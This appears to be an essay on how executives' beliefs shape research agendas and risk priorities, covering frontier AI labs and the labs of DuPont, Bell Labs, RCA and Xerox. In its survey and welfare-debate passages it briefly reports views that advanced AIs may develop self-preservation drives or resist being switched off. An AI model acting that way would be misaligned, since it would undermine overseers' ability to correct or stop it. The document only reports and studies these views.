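# How executives' beliefs shape research agendas and risk priorities in AI labs

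## How a leader's beliefs can reach a laboratory's work, and how to test whether they did

Executives who run corporate research laboratories hold beliefs about which technologies will work, what is worth building and what is dangerous. Management scholars have long disagreed about how much such beliefs matter. Some think a company's surroundings and inertia leave its leader little to decide, while others think the leader's choices determine its direction. The question now matters for frontier labs, the few companies that train some of the most capable AI models, because their leaders disagree about what those models are and what harm they might do.

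In January 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published a "constitution" that it uses in training them. In it, Anthropic writes that it does not know whether Claude is a moral patient, meaning a being whose interests count morally, and that the issue is "live enough to warrant caution". Mustafa Suleyman, who heads AI at Microsoft, attacked this position in September. In *A warning about 'model welfare'* (2026), he wrote that AIs "do not feel, experience, or suffer" and that an AI that believes it may be conscious could be impossible to control. By December he had said that Microsoft would not adopt comparable measures and that he would oppose them as long as he held his post, according to EconoTimes' *Microsoft's Suleyman Says Claude Welfare Training Could Make Model Harder to Control* (2026).

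AI companies pursue different projects and worry about different risks, even though they can read the same research on consciousness and recruit from the same pool. Nolan (2026), in *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent*, reported figures from Zeki Data, which tracks 20,900 researchers and engineers at ten companies. Of those who left DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, in the year to August 2026, 25% went to Anthropic, 21% to Meta and 14% to OpenAI. Microsoft was also bidding for them.

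An executive worldview is a leader's connected beliefs about what technology will do, what is valuable and what is dangerous, where the evidence has not settled these questions. Once it has, the leader's belief explains little, because any competent successor would share it. A laboratory's research agenda is the projects it funds and staffs, which may differ from those it announces. Its risk priorities are the dangers it studies, measures and is willing to make sacrifices to avoid. For example, Anthropic's uncertainty about Claude's moral status is part of a worldview, while its "ongoing efforts on model welfare" are part of its research agenda if it funds and staffs them.

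### From a belief to a project

The management scholars Hambrick and Mason proposed in 1984 that a company's choices reflect the people at its top, an idea now called upper echelons theory. A strategic situation holds more information than anyone can take in, so executives rely on their experience and values. In *Upper Echelons Theory*, Bekos and Chari (2026) describe how this filters information. Executives direct their attention to some areas and not others, notice only part of what is there, and interpret that part through their existing assumptions. As a result, two honest people can interpret the same briefing differently.

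Evidence for the theory is more limited for beliefs than for other traits. Executives seldom take psychological tests, so researchers have mostly used their age, education and career as proxies for their beliefs. In *Social, Behavioral, and Cognitive Influences on Upper Echelons During Strategy Process*, Bromiley and Rau (2016) reviewed 149 articles from about ten years and found much more on chief executives' personalities than on their thinking. Testing whether a belief influenced a laboratory's work requires tracing its effect on particular decisions.

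A leader's beliefs first shape a lab's work when a founder picks a problem and people join to work on it. That founding belief can still cause problems for a later leader after the company has dropped it. A former DeepMind engineer told Nolan that anyone who arrived before 2023 "thought they were joining an AI research lab" and then had to build products for Google. Current and former staff linked a run of departures to this change, as well as to better-paid offers from rivals and low morale.

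Hiring spreads a belief without anyone having to argue for it. Fortune (2025) reported that Anthropic's commitment to safety appears to have attracted some top engineers. Its example was Jan Leike, who left OpenAI for Anthropic in 2024, complaining that OpenAI put "shiny products" ahead of safety. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025 about AI systems that take over AI research. Eleven were current or former staff of frontier labs. Participants from the labs said that "deep believers" often join them from universities and that leaders raise the subject unprompted. One of them said such talk is "encouraged by the top", while a doctoral student said that academics who bring it up risk being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot".

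These interviews cannot separate the leaders' influence from two other explanations that participants offered. One is that lab staff had watched the models improve at close range, and the other is that companies that depend on investors' money benefit from grand predictions. The sample was also small and far from random. Field and colleagues invited 182 people, and 25 of them took part.

Leaders turn their beliefs into a research agenda through budgets. Computing time is often the scarce resource in a frontier lab, and a chip that is answering customers' questions cannot run an experiment. Participants in ten of the 25 interviews described this trade-off. How to divide the chips depends on what a leader expects future research to be worth, which can only be estimated. Leaders also reassign staff. According to a Financial Times report that Nolan cites, by July 2026 DeepMind had reassigned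 most of the researchers who wrote its paper on AlphaFold2, the system that predicts the shapes of proteins. Some went to Gemini, Google's main family of commercial models, and others to genomics, enzyme design or nuclear fusion.

Published papers give outsiders a partial view of where a laboratory's research effort goes. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) covers 9,439 papers on generative AI published by five companies and six American universities between January 2020 and March 2025, and classes 1,178 of them as work on safety or reliability. The companies concentrated on testing models before release and on alignment research, which tries to make AI systems pursue the aims their developers intend. About 4% of company papers dealt with persuasion, misinformation, medical and financial uses, or similar risks that appear once people use the products.

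Strauss and colleagues name two causes for the gap. A company has little reason to publicise harm from its own products, and a philosophy centred on existential risk, the risk that AI destroys humanity or permanently ruins its future, places the danger in the model rather than in its use. Either cause would produce the same gap, so the counts don't distinguish between them. Universities have no chatbots to protect, yet their share was only 6%. Strauss and colleagues think the philosophy spread to academia too, but they note that outside researchers cannot get data on deployed systems, which would keep the figure low whatever anyone believed.

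Such counts also depend on what a laboratory allows its researchers to publish. The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that DeepMind had introduced stricter internal review and a six-month embargo on some generative AI papers, and that its researchers found it harder to publish work that might expose weaknesses in products. A laboratory can therefore study a danger without leaving any public record of the work. Leaders also control the release of models. Of the 25 researchers Field and colleagues interviewed, 17 expected companies or governments to increasingly reserve systems with advanced coding or research skills for internal use.

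Beliefs also affect which bad news reaches a lab's leaders. A leader who considers a danger imaginary is unlikely to order tests for it, and without tests there are no results to report. Staff also learn what their leader wants to hear about. One interviewee at a frontier lab praised leaders who talk openly about worries over runaway AI progress and "bring them up on their own". A researcher whose leader laughed at such worries would have reason to keep quiet. This route is the hardest to document because silence leaves few records for outsiders to find unless a court or a journalist obtains internal files.

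### Whether such beliefs come in bundles

If a leader's beliefs are connected, one conviction can affect many projects, and a view on one question helps predict views on others. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) offers some evidence that they are connected. (P(doom) is slang for the probability that AI causes a catastrophe.) Field emailed 1,090 people, most of them authors at NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, and 111 replied. Two thirds of the respondents were academics, 18 worked in industry and about ten were safety researchers. They rated nine statements on a five-point scale before and after reading a short text about AI.

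The answers fell into two clusters. In the cluster that Field calls "AI as controllable tool", people who expected future AIs to have no goals of their own also tended to think that catastrophic risks are overstated and that one can always switch off a misbehaving system. In the other, "AI as uncontrollable agent", people who expected advanced AIs to develop a drive to preserve themselves also tended to think that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophe. Opinions about how soon to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which the survey defined as AI that outdoes the best human scientists at research, were divided in a similar way. Respondents who wanted AGI soon rated the claim about switching systems off 3.4 out of 5 on average, while those who wanted nobody ever to build it rated the claim 1.8.

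The beliefs within each cluster are only loosely linked, though. Respondents' agreement that AGI is too far away to worry about correlated at 0.33 with their agreement that catastrophic risks are overstated, so one answer accounts for about a tenth of the variation in the other. Some 77% of respondents thought that researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43% thought such risks overstated, so at least roughly a fifth must have held both views, one from each cluster.

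Field suggests that many sceptics do not know the safety literature. Among people familiar with scalable oversight, the study of how to supervise AI systems more capable than their supervisors, 15% trusted the off switch, against 41% of the rest. The causation could as easily run the other way, since people who fear a danger read about it. The reading exercise did not settle the matter. Its four texts, which ranged from an essay on alignment fears to a magazine piece that mentioned no catastrophe, barely changed the ratings, and only 87 respondents reached it. Field surveyed researchers and engineers, not executives, and nine in ten of those invited did not answer. For executives, the survey supports the modest inference that views on what AI is and how dangerous it is tend to go together, and that a few minutes' reading does not change them much.

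### How much room a leader has

A leader's beliefs can affect a laboratory's work only if the leader is able to act on them. In 1987 Hambrick and Finkelstein called the range of choices open to an executive, given the market, the law, the owners and the staff, managerial discretion. They argued that how much managers matter varies between organisations, and tried to identify what it depends on. They wanted to reconcile population ecologists, who argued that organisations are too inert and their surroundings too confining for managers to matter much, with theorists of strategic choice, who argued that managers' decisions make organisations what they are.

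Wangrow, Schepker and Barker (2015), in *Managerial Discretion*, review what determines how much discretion executives have. They should have more where a market is growing, demand is volatile and rival products differ considerably, and less under heavy regulation or where a few competitors, suppliers or buyers hold the power. Inside the company, spare cash and available talent increase discretion, while size, age, an ingrained culture, powerful insiders and money already invested in plant reduce it. Discretion also depends on the executive's character. Someone who tolerates ambiguity and thinks that results depend on their own actions will see options that a more fatalistic colleague misses.

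Little of this list has firm support. Wangrow and colleagues found 45 empirical studies of discretion, four of which examined where it comes from. In one of those four, Hambrick and Abrahamson (1995) had a panel of academics and analysts rate executives' discretion in 17 industries. The ratings rose with market growth and with spending on research and advertising, fell with capital intensity (heavy investment in plant and equipment), and were unrelated to regulation or unstable demand. *The concept of managerial discretion in corporate governance* (Andersen, 2017) objects that nobody has yet built and tested a measure that covers the environment, the organisation and the individual together.

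Frontier labs fit the list only partly. They spend heavily on research in a fast-growing market, which should give their leaders wide discretion. But they also spend enormous sums on computing and need investors to fund it; a startup founder told Field and colleagues that labs have to "raise another $20 billion every year". The threat of staff leaving also constrains a leader who wants to change direction. Zeki's figures show about 12 arrivals at DeepMind for every departure in the second quarter of 2023 and about two in the third quarter of 2026. After departures, the leader may find it easier to change direction, because the people most likely to object have left.

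### Four checks on a claim of influence

A leader with discretion could have shaped the work but did not necessarily do so. Four checks help to establish whether the leader did, and they guard against different mistakes.

One test is to compare a laboratory's work before and after a change of leader. If projects shift soon after the handover while the market and the owners stay the same, the leader is the most likely cause. But boards often choose a new leader because they already want a change, as Bekos and Chari point out, and the new leader is then carrying out the board's beliefs. Changes can also come later if the former leader stays on. Wangrow and colleagues summarise a 2012 study by Quigley and Hambrick of companies whose former chief executive remained as chair. Those companies moved less money between activities, sold fewer businesses and lost fewer senior managers, and the changes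 came once the former chief executive had left.

DeepMind's succession shows how rarely a change of leader isolates the effect of that leader's beliefs. In August 2026 Demis Hassabis, its co-founder and chief executive, gave up day-to-day control to Koray Kavukcuoglu, the chief technology officer, and said he would become chairman. Several senior researchers, including the chief scientist, Jeff Dean, left on the afternoon this was announced. Hassabis's continued presence could therefore explain why DeepMind's agenda stays the same, if it does, and the departures could explain any change.

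A same-evidence comparison requires laboratories that saw the same evidence under different leaders. If they chose differently, the evidence cannot have determined their choices. The dispute over model welfare looks like such a case, but the worldviews of Suleyman and Anthropic's leaders do not necessarily explain it, because the two companies also differ in customers, owners and staff, and each has private knowledge of its own models. If laboratories made the same choice, the evidence may have determined it, or their leaders may already have shared a worldview.

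A leader who gives up revenue, time or colleagues to act on a belief probably holds it, so such sacrifices are better evidence than statements. The sacrifice can be smaller than it looks, however. Anthropic spends money and staff time on safety work, but if that work also attracts engineers whom every rival wants, as Fortune suggested, the company recovers part of what it spends. Suleyman's refusal to adopt welfare measures doesn't require Microsoft to give up anything obvious, so it is weak evidence of how strongly he holds his view. Inaction is also ambiguous, since a leader who does nothing may have the conviction but lack the power to act.

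It also helps to know whether the leader stated the belief before they stood to gain from it. If they did, they cannot have invented it later as an excuse. Suleyman's essay does not meet this standard by itself, because he was already running Microsoft's AI business when he wrote it. A statement from before he had such products to sell would be stronger evidence. Even early statements have weaknesses as evidence, because people choose careers that suit their convictions, and journalists and biographers tend to report the early remarks that came true and omit the rest. A leader may also sincerely hold a belief for twenty years without it affecting the laboratory's work, because customers and owners decide what the laboratory does. Finding that out requires a comparison with another leader or another laboratory.

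## DuPont and Bell Labs, 1926–1959: research directors with a theory of research

In 1930 the American chemical company DuPont changed its research director while one of its chemists, Wallace Carothers, was in the middle of the work that led to nylon. The outgoing director, Charles Stine, thought a company should pay scientists to discover new facts, while his successor, Elmer Bolton, thought research should aim at products. Carothers worked under both men, so his projects under each can be compared, though the comparison is imperfect.

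Mervin Kelly, who became director of research at Bell Telephone Laboratories in 1936, held views close to Stine's and acted on them until he retired in 1959. Bell Labs did research for most of the American telephone system. It had a much steadier source of money than DuPont's laboratory, so historians disagree about whether to credit Kelly or the money for its most famous invention, the transistor.

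### Stine's case for pure science

DuPont made little besides explosives for most of its first century, then expanded into other chemicals, often by buying inventions from outside. *The Origins of the Basic Inventions Underlying Du Pont's Major Product* (Mueller, 1962) traces the sources of 25 of DuPont's most important new products and processes from 1920 to 1950. Viscose rayon and cellophane came from French companies. Freon, the refrigerant that decades later drew DuPont into the ozone layer dispute, came from General Motors.

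In December 1926 Stine, who directed the chemical department, sent DuPont's executive committee a memo asking it to fund "pure science work". The company's existing research applied known facts to practical problems, and he wanted chemists to look for new facts. General Electric and the Bell System already had research laboratories, but Distillations' *Nylon* describes Stine's insistence on "pure" research as fairly radical for a company focused on profits.

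Stine gave four reasons for pure research, according to the American Chemical Society's *Wallace Carothers and the Development of Nylon*. It would raise DuPont's prestige, make it easier to recruit chemists with doctorates, and strengthen the company's ties to university departments, and it might also produce something of practical value. Only the last benefit required a useful discovery, so the committee could expect some return even if the science led to nothing DuPont could sell.

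The committee approved a slightly modified version of Stine's proposal in March 1927. Stine received $25,000 a month, permission to hire 25 chemists, and a new laboratory that the staff soon nicknamed "Purity Hall". The funding was modest for DuPont, which in 1934 alone spent $1 million on improving rayon, more than three times Stine's annual allowance.

Stine found it harder to recruit chemists than to get funding, because academics doubted that a company would let them do pure research. Carothers, a young instructor at Harvard who disliked lecturing, also hesitated. He accepted after Stine convinced him that he could work on whatever interested him and would have an ample budget. DuPont offered him $6,000 a year, nearly double his Harvard salary, and a staff of chemists with new doctorates.

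Carothers started in February 1928 and chose a question that divided chemists, the structure of polymers such as rubber, cellulose and proteins. Many eminent chemists thought polymers were clusters of small molecules held together by some unknown force. The German chemist Hermann Staudinger thought they were long chains joined by ordinary chemical bonds. Carothers tried to settle the matter by building such chains from small molecules with a reactive group at each end, so that each could attach to two neighbours. His first chains were shorter than he wanted because the reaction also produced water, which stopped them growing.

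### Bolton and the road to nylon

Bolton had run DuPont's research on dyes and had long wanted to make synthetic rubber. Early in 1930 he asked Carothers to look into polymers based on acetylene. Julius Nieuwland, a chemist at Notre Dame University, had been turning this gas into compounds similar to the building block of natural rubber. In March Arnold Collins, who worked for Carothers, put aside a few test tubes of an unknown liquid. Some days later it had set into a solid that bounced. DuPont began large-scale production of this rubber, later called neoprene, in 1932. It cost too much to replace natural rubber, but it resisted oil and heat, and DuPont found small, profitable markets for it.

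A second discovery came in April 1930 from the question that Carothers had chosen under Stine. His colleague Julian Hill used a new device, the molecular still, to remove water from the reaction, and obtained a polyester with chains about three times as heavy as before. Hill could draw it into threads, which became strong and elastic when he stretched them after cooling. But they melted in boiling water, so nobody could have washed clothes made from them. Carothers and Hill then tried polyamides, which withstood heat but made no better fibres. Carothers dropped them for a while, and by 1933 DuPont's work on fully synthetic fibres had stopped.

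Bolton was still convinced that a usable fibre was possible, and in 1934 he urged Carothers to return to the problem. In May Donald Coffman, on Carothers's team, pulled a good fibre from a polyamide, but its main ingredient was very difficult to make. Within a year the team had two better candidates. Carothers preferred one called 5,10, after the number of carbon atoms in each of its two ingredients. Bolton wanted 6,6, because DuPont could make its ingredients more easily from benzene, which came from coal tar. Carothers's declining mental health increasingly kept him away from the laboratory, and in July 1935 DuPont chose 6,6 for production. Carothers took his own life in April 1937, eighteen months before the company announced the fibre under the name nylon. By 1948 nylon was bringing in $120 million a year.

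Bolton's decision to resume the work is the clearest evidence of his influence. Carothers, who had been hired to follow his own interests, had stopped, and four years of failures gave Bolton little reason for confidence. His choice of 6,6 is weaker evidence of his beliefs, since most managers would have preferred the fibre with the more accessible ingredients. Bolton could revive the project only because Stine had hired Carothers and let him study a question with no obvious use. A director who wanted clearly defined applications would have had little reason to do either in 1927.

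It is hard to say how much of the wider change at DuPont Bolton caused, because the Depression began only months before he took over, and falling sales would have given any director a reason to want products sooner. The laboratory also had the two discoveries of 1930 to develop just as the directors changed. Stine might have moved chemists onto them too, especially the fibre, since DuPont already sold rayon and, as Mueller points out, could easily see what a new fibre might be worth.

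The change of leadership was also only partial. According to the encyclopedia entry *Stine, Charles Milton Altland*, Stine became a vice-president of DuPont in 1930 and advised the executive committee on research. Lammot du Pont, the company's president since 1926, stayed in the post until 1940. Some of the old programme also survived under Bolton. In 1934 DuPont hired the physical chemist Paul Flory to apply mathematics to polymers, work that contributed to his Nobel Prize forty years later. His model of how fast the molecules joined also helped engineers produce nylon in bulk.

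How much DuPont's leaders risked on nylon depends on what it cost to develop. The American Chemical Society gives the widely repeated figure of $27 million. Mueller calls public statements about the cost misleading at best, and relies instead on a report by a visitor from Imperial Chemical Industries, DuPont's British partner, who studied the project in 1938. The visitor put the cost of research before the pilot plant at $787,000 and the total cost at about $1.96 million, including the pilot plant and sales development. Mueller sees no reason why DuPont would have understated its costs to a partner it wanted to impress. If the lower figure is right, Stine and Bolton needed their superiors to tolerate years of uncertainty, but not to gamble the company's future.

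Outside records like this one are a useful check because DuPont helped shape how its research was remembered. The main scholarly account, David Hounshell and John Kenly Smith's *Science and Corporate Strategy*, began as an idea of Edward Jefferson, a former research chemist who ran DuPont from 1981 to 1986. He thought a history of the company's research would make an important contribution, according to the American Institute of Physics' *David A. Hounshell and John K. Smith research notes*.

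### Kelly looks beyond the vacuum tube

Kelly had trained as a physicist at the University of Chicago under Robert Millikan, who measured the charge of the electron. In *Mervin Joe Kelly*, Pierce (1975) writes that this work convinced Kelly that people must investigate nature before they can put it to practical use. If so, he formed the belief before he had a laboratory budget to defend, though Pierce wrote this more than fifty years later.

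From 1928 to 1934 Kelly ran the development of vacuum tubes, which amplified telephone signals that faded over long distances. His group extended the life of some tubes from 1,000 hours to 80,000, but tubes were still bulky and fragile, and they wasted power. Telephone exchanges connected calls with relays, electrically operated switches whose moving parts made them expensive to maintain. Kelly hoped to replace the relays with switches that had no moving parts. He expected to make them from semiconductors, materials such as silicon that conduct electricity less well than metals but better than insulators.

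Engineers already used semiconductors to make rectifiers, devices that let current flow in only one direction, but didn't understand how the devices worked. Kelly called the process "cookbookery". For some devices Bell Labs used copper from one particular mine because it gave the best results, and nobody knew why. Kelly concluded that the laboratory needed physicists who understood solids, according to Invention & Technology's *What Made Bell Labs Great*.

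The Depression, which may have pushed DuPont away from pure science, made it easier for Kelly to hire scientists. By one historian's count, US companies and universities had a total of four research openings for physicists in 1937. Kelly toured the universities making offers. *What the Legendary Bell Labs Can Teach Us About Innovation* (Gertner, 2026) recounts that he talked to William Shockley at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, telephoned New York for permission to hire him, and expected an answer on the spot. In 1938 Kelly let Shockley and a few colleagues choose their own problems within semiconductor research. Two years later he told his superiors that such studies would not "bring immediate results applicable to our business" but might prove very important.

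During the Second World War, researchers at Bell Labs and Purdue University learned to make much purer silicon and germanium for radar. In July 1945 Kelly, by then executive vice-president, reorganised the physics department around the physics of solids. Until then, the department had concentrated on subjects related to vacuum tubes.

It is not clear whose idea this was. *Invention & Technology* credits Kelly, who expected other wartime radar laboratories to compete in semiconductors. Nelson (1962), who used laboratory records and talked to Bell scientists and managers, writes in *The Link Between Science and Invention* that Shockley believed strongly in expanding the work and convinced Kelly and others. The two accounts are compatible, since Kelly had hired Shockley and encouraged him to look for new telephone devices. But if Nelson is right, Kelly's beliefs shaped the research agenda partly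 through people he had chosen, who then influenced him.

The solid-state group cost about half a million dollars a year, enough for 20 to 30 scientists, and probably fewer than half of them worked on semiconductors. In its early reports, the group described its aim as understanding these materials and did not mention an amplifier, but Shockley wanted to build one. He planned to apply an external electric field to a piece of semiconductor to change the number of electrons free to carry current through it. In tests, the effect was about a thousandth of what he had calculated and was sometimes in the wrong direction.

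John Bardeen, a theorist in the group, proposed that electrons trapped at the surface were blocking the field. In late 1947, while investigating this, he and Walter Brattain placed two contacts close together on a germanium crystal and found that current through one increased the current through the other. This device was the first transistor. They had not designed the experiment to produce that result, and explaining it helped Shockley work out the theory of a better type, the junction transistor. Bell Labs had built a reliable one by 1951.

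Nelson found that managers at Bell Labs seldom told scientists what to study and steered research mainly through hiring. The laboratory employed no geneticists and few organic chemists, so its scientists rarely started work far removed from communications. Managers sometimes asked people to change direction, but Nelson reports that hiring and informal pressure usually made this unnecessary.

Kelly's influence is easier to see in how he handled the transistor after its discovery. He believed that scientists who had to turn their inventions into products would lose touch with their field. Companies often moved successful researchers into development. Kelly instead gave the transistor to a separate development group, leaving Shockley free to continue his research, and the junction transistor followed.

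### Kelly or the monopoly

The American Telephone and Telegraph Company (AT&T) and its manufacturing subsidiary, Western Electric, jointly owned Bell Labs. These three companies and AT&T's local telephone companies formed the Bell System, a government-regulated monopoly. Riordan (2010) writes in *Resuscitating industrial research without monopoly money* that a few pennies of every dollar customers paid for long-distance calls funded research and development at Bell Labs and Western Electric. Noll (2015), an engineer at Bell Labs in the mid-1960s, writes in *Memories* that research then took only about 0.3% of the Bell System's revenue.

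The monopoly made it easier for AT&T to wait for results. The company could expect to be running the telephone network in twenty years, so an invention that took that long would still be useful, and no rival would develop it first. The duty to serve the whole network also gave the researchers plenty to work on. Arno Penzias, who won a Nobel Prize for work at Bell Labs, described it to Gertner as "a problem-rich environment". Engineers had to carry more calls over longer distances at lower cost, and when they succeeded, Western Electric could manufacture the equipment and the telephone companies could install it.

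Other companies' behaviour supports the view that the money mattered more than Kelly. Riordan notes that General Electric and IBM, which had different leaders but also dominated important markets, paid for long-term research too. After the government broke up the Bell System in 1984, Bell Labs struggled to maintain Kelly's approach. Penzias, by then its vice-president for research, kept to that approach as long as he could, but in 1990 he reorganised the laboratory to respond to the company's near-term needs.

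Noll studied the effects of the breakup for the National Science Foundation a few years afterwards and found that funding and staffing had held up well, so a lack of money does not seem to have been the problem at first. But AT&T now had competitors and could no longer count on keeping its customers until a slow project paid off. The monopoly had given managers confidence about the future as well as a large budget.

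But Bell Labs had the same monopoly before Kelly took charge of research, and it had been less generous with its scientists. In the 1920s Clinton Davisson had to persuade managers to let him pursue the experiments that showed electrons behaving as waves and later won him a Nobel Prize. In 1932 Karl Jansky discovered that some of the static on radio telephones came from outer space, and managers barred him from studying it further. John Mayo, a later president of Bell Labs, told Gertner that one could only speculate about why Kelly's generation invested so heavily in "the unknown". Nobody had forced them to fund the physics of solids, and telephone companies in other countries did not fund it.

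Comparing Bell Labs before and after 1936 somewhat exaggerates Kelly's role. Physicists had only recently begun to explain semiconductors with quantum mechanics, so an earlier director would have had less to build on. Bell Labs had also hired Brattain in 1929 to study rectifiers, seven years before Kelly took over its research.

Even so, the telephone companies did not fund research automatically. Kelly twice offered to resign to the president of AT&T because he thought important work was underfunded, and both times he got the money. His willingness to risk his job suggests conviction, although Pierce also saw some showmanship in it. Pierce is a sympathetic source, since Kelly had recruited him in the 1930s and he admits to having regarded Kelly as "an almost supernatural force".

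The monopoly best explains why Bell Labs could afford to wait for results, while Kelly's beliefs help explain why it was investing in the physics of solids. Kelly may have underestimated how much he owed to the monopoly. He thought that any company with at least 50 professional staff could profitably put a tenth of them into basic research. Pierce objected that Kelly may have expected too much research from industry because he had spent his career in a service business with steady income, whereas manufacturers' markets and revenues fluctuate.

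Other companies also benefited from Kelly's work. In 1956 AT&T settled an antitrust case by giving up its existing transistor patent rights and agreeing to stay out of the general computer market. Texas Instruments used its access to Bell's patents to build a transistor business, and in 1958 it became one of the first companies to make an integrated circuit. AT&T could withstand losing that business because it still had the telephone network.

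## RCA and Xerox, 1965–1986: executives who misjudged their laboratories' work

In the 1970s, RCA and Xerox paid for research as ambitious as Stine's or Kelly's, and their executives became known for misjudging the results. RCA, which made televisions and owned the NBC network, backed its laboratory's video player until it had lost more than half a billion dollars. Xerox, which made copiers, had a working personal computer in 1973 but left other companies to build the personal computer industry. RCA's leaders seem to have trusted their laboratory too much and Xerox's too little, but both groups judged new inventions by the products that had made their companies rich.

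### What radio and television taught RCA

David Sarnoff ran RCA from 1930 until the late 1960s. When he was a young manager at its predecessor, American Marconi, his superiors ignored his proposal to sell a "Radio Music Box" for the home. After broadcasting began, RCA's sales rose from $11 million in 1922 to $50 million in 1924. By 1923 Sarnoff had picked television as the next big product. The inventor Vladimir Zworykin told him in 1928 that a commercial system would take four men and $100,000. RCA spent $9 million to $10 million before the picture was good enough, much of it during the Depression. Its manufacturing executives would have been content to keep making radios, but Sarnoff overruled them, and in 1947 RCA sold more television equipment than the rest of the industry combined.

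Colour television was a harder test of his persistence. RCA's first colour sets, in 1954, cost about $1,000 and sold so badly that several rivals withdrew theirs. RCA sustained colour television almost alone until the early 1960s, when the public started buying sets. By 1965 colour television was a $3 billion industry, and RCA was as prosperous as it had been in the 1920s.

In *The Business of Research*, Graham (1986) shows how these two successes became the standard by which RCA judged every later product. Even recently hired executives explained current events to her with stories about Sarnoff's era. The obvious lesson was that a company will end up with an industry if it keeps spending while everyone else doubts. But Sarnoff had advantages that his successors lacked. RCA had long licensed its radio patents as a package, which gave rivals little reason to do their own research, until an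 antitrust case ended the practice in 1958. RCA also faced many more competitors in electronics after the war.

In 1951 Sarnoff publicly asked his researchers for a machine that would record television on magnetic tape. Ampex, a small Californian company, built one first, in 1956. The embarrassment affected how the laboratory assessed tape from then on, and many of its scientists came to consider tape a "spent technology".

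### The VideoDisc

In 1964, James Hillier, who ran the RCA Laboratories in Princeton, was worried about their future. By some estimates, the main market for televisions would be declining by 1970, and people in the product divisions called the laboratories "the country club". Hillier wanted the rest of the company to see them as "a life raft not an albatross", which would take a product as big as television. That spring his directors agreed to look for a cheap machine that could play recorded pictures through a television set.

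Several groups competed to design it, using magnetic tape, a vinyl disc, or Holotape, which stored pictures as holograms. The disc looked like a gramophone record but had to hold about 200 times as much information. A stylus with a tiny electrode ran along the groove, and the capacitance between electrode and disc (their capacity to store electric charge) varied with the distance between them. Circuits in the player turned these variations into pictures and sound. The laboratory soon concluded that tape had little potential for a breakthrough and passed it to engineers at the consumer division in Indianapolis. The engineers disagreed and developed a tape machine, but in 1975 headquarters chose the disc and reassigned many of them to work on it.

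Sarnoff's son Robert, who had succeeded him, abandoned RCA's computer business in 1971 and wrote off $250 million. RCA hoped that a video player would restore its reputation, and researchers who had worked on computers were free to help. In a memoir on the website CED Magic, an RCA executive recalls that Robert Sarnoff, who had announced Holotape too early, ordered his staff to keep the videodisc "in the laboratory until finished". His father, by contrast, had wanted researchers to see their equipment working in the field as early as possible. According to the memoir, nobody told Robert that the disc depended on manufacturing processes RCA had never tried.

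Edgar Griffiths, who became chief executive in 1976, was known for watching profits. Graham thinks the disc was certainly not the product he would have chosen for his first big gamble, but in February 1981 he presented it by satellite to 14,000 distributors and dealers. The player cost $499. RCA expected to sell 200,000 in the first year and predicted annual retail sales of $7.5 billion for the whole business by 1990.

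Buyers had other choices. Sony's Betamax and Matsushita's VHS recorders cost around $900, but they could also record broadcasts, so their owners did not depend on a catalogue of films. RCA sold VHS machines itself, because its consumer division had turned to Matsushita after losing its own tape project. Philips and its American partner MCA offered a disc that a laser read without touching it, but their player cost over $750 and many discs were faulty. Too few people bought players, although Television Digest's *Videodisc Boom or Bust* (1982) reported that those who did wanted far more discs than expected, and that RCA had raised its forecast from eight a year per player to about 26.

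In April 1984 RCA announced that it would stop making videodisc players. *RCA Defends Timing of Videodisk Canceling* (Salmans, 1984) put the losses at about $575 million, and *Slipped Disc* (Koepp, 1984) put them at $580 million. Thornton Bradshaw, by then chief executive, told Salmans that the prospect of losing another $100 million that year had finally convinced him. General Electric bought RCA in 1986.

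No single chief executive deserves most of the blame. The disc survived several changes of leader, including one to a leader who disliked risk, which suggests that no one leader's personal beliefs mattered much. The belief that RCA should create the next television came from David Sarnoff and persisted in the laboratory he built, where managers also had their own jobs and standing to protect. Sobel's *RCA* (1986) likewise traces much of the company's "dry rot" to how David Sarnoff ran it.

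Griffiths did make a sacrifice for the disc. RCA (1981) listed the cost of the launch among three reasons for a considerable fall in its earnings that quarter. But Graham suspects that backing out looked like the greatest risk by then. If so, the sacrifice is poor evidence that he believed in the product.

Graham's account is unusually good evidence because she began her interviews in 1976, before people could adjust their memories to fit the project's failure. She had fewer interviews about the launch and what followed. Her history also shows that RCA was not alone in its error, since Philips, MCA, Pioneer and a Matsushita subsidiary all saw much the same market and developed discs. But Matsushita was also making tape recorders, while RCA had given up developing its own.

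### Xerox and the Palo Alto Research Center

Xerox owed its fortune to its president, Joe Wilson, who had gone against expert opinion. In 1959 the company, then called Haloid, had a new office copier, the 914, that cost about $2,000 to make, while typical office machines sold for $300. Kodak, General Electric and IBM all declined to become its partner, and consultants told IBM that the 914 had no future in ordinary offices. *The role of the business model in capturing value from innovation* (Chesbrough and Rosenbloom, 2002) describes how Wilson leased the machine instead of selling it. Customers paid $95 a month, which included 2,000 copies, and four cents for each additional copy. They made about 2,000 copies a day. Revenue grew by 41% a year for twelve years and reached $2.5 billion in 1972.

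Peter McColough, who had led sales of the 914, became chief executive in 1968. Growth in copiers was starting to slow, and he announced that Xerox would develop "the architecture of information". His speechwriter later admitted that neither of them had had a specific meaning in mind for the phrase. In 1969 McColough bought a computer manufacturer, Scientific Data Systems, for about a billion dollars. Jack Goldman, the head of research, recalled in IEEE Spectrum's *Xerox Parc's Engineers on How They Invented the Future* (1985) that he promptly told McColough a computer company had better have a research laboratory. The Palo Alto Research Center (PARC) opened in California in 1970.

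McColough's worldview therefore explains why PARC existed better than what it did. Goldman chose George Pake, a physicist and university provost, to run it. Pake hired Robert Taylor, who had funded much of America's computer research at the Defense Department's research agency, to help him recruit. Anyone with an idea had to persuade colleagues to join, as managers did not assign projects. In Taylor's laboratory, staff presented ideas in a room full of beanbags, where, according to the Computer History Museum's *Xerox PARC*, the criticism could be brutal. The founders agreed to build only systems that a hundred people could use. When they wanted a computer from Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC), a rival of Scientific Data Systems, Xerox resisted, so they built an equivalent themselves.

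Their best-known machine, the Alto, began in 1972 when Butler Lampson and Chuck Thacker offered to build their colleague Alan Kay a computer with money he had set aside for other equipment. The first Alto was working by April 1973. Most researchers elsewhere still shared large computers, but an Alto served one person and could show documents in several typefaces on its screen. By the end of 1976, PARC's researchers and others were using 200 Altos. Ethernet, a cable network, connected the machines to one another and to a laser printer.

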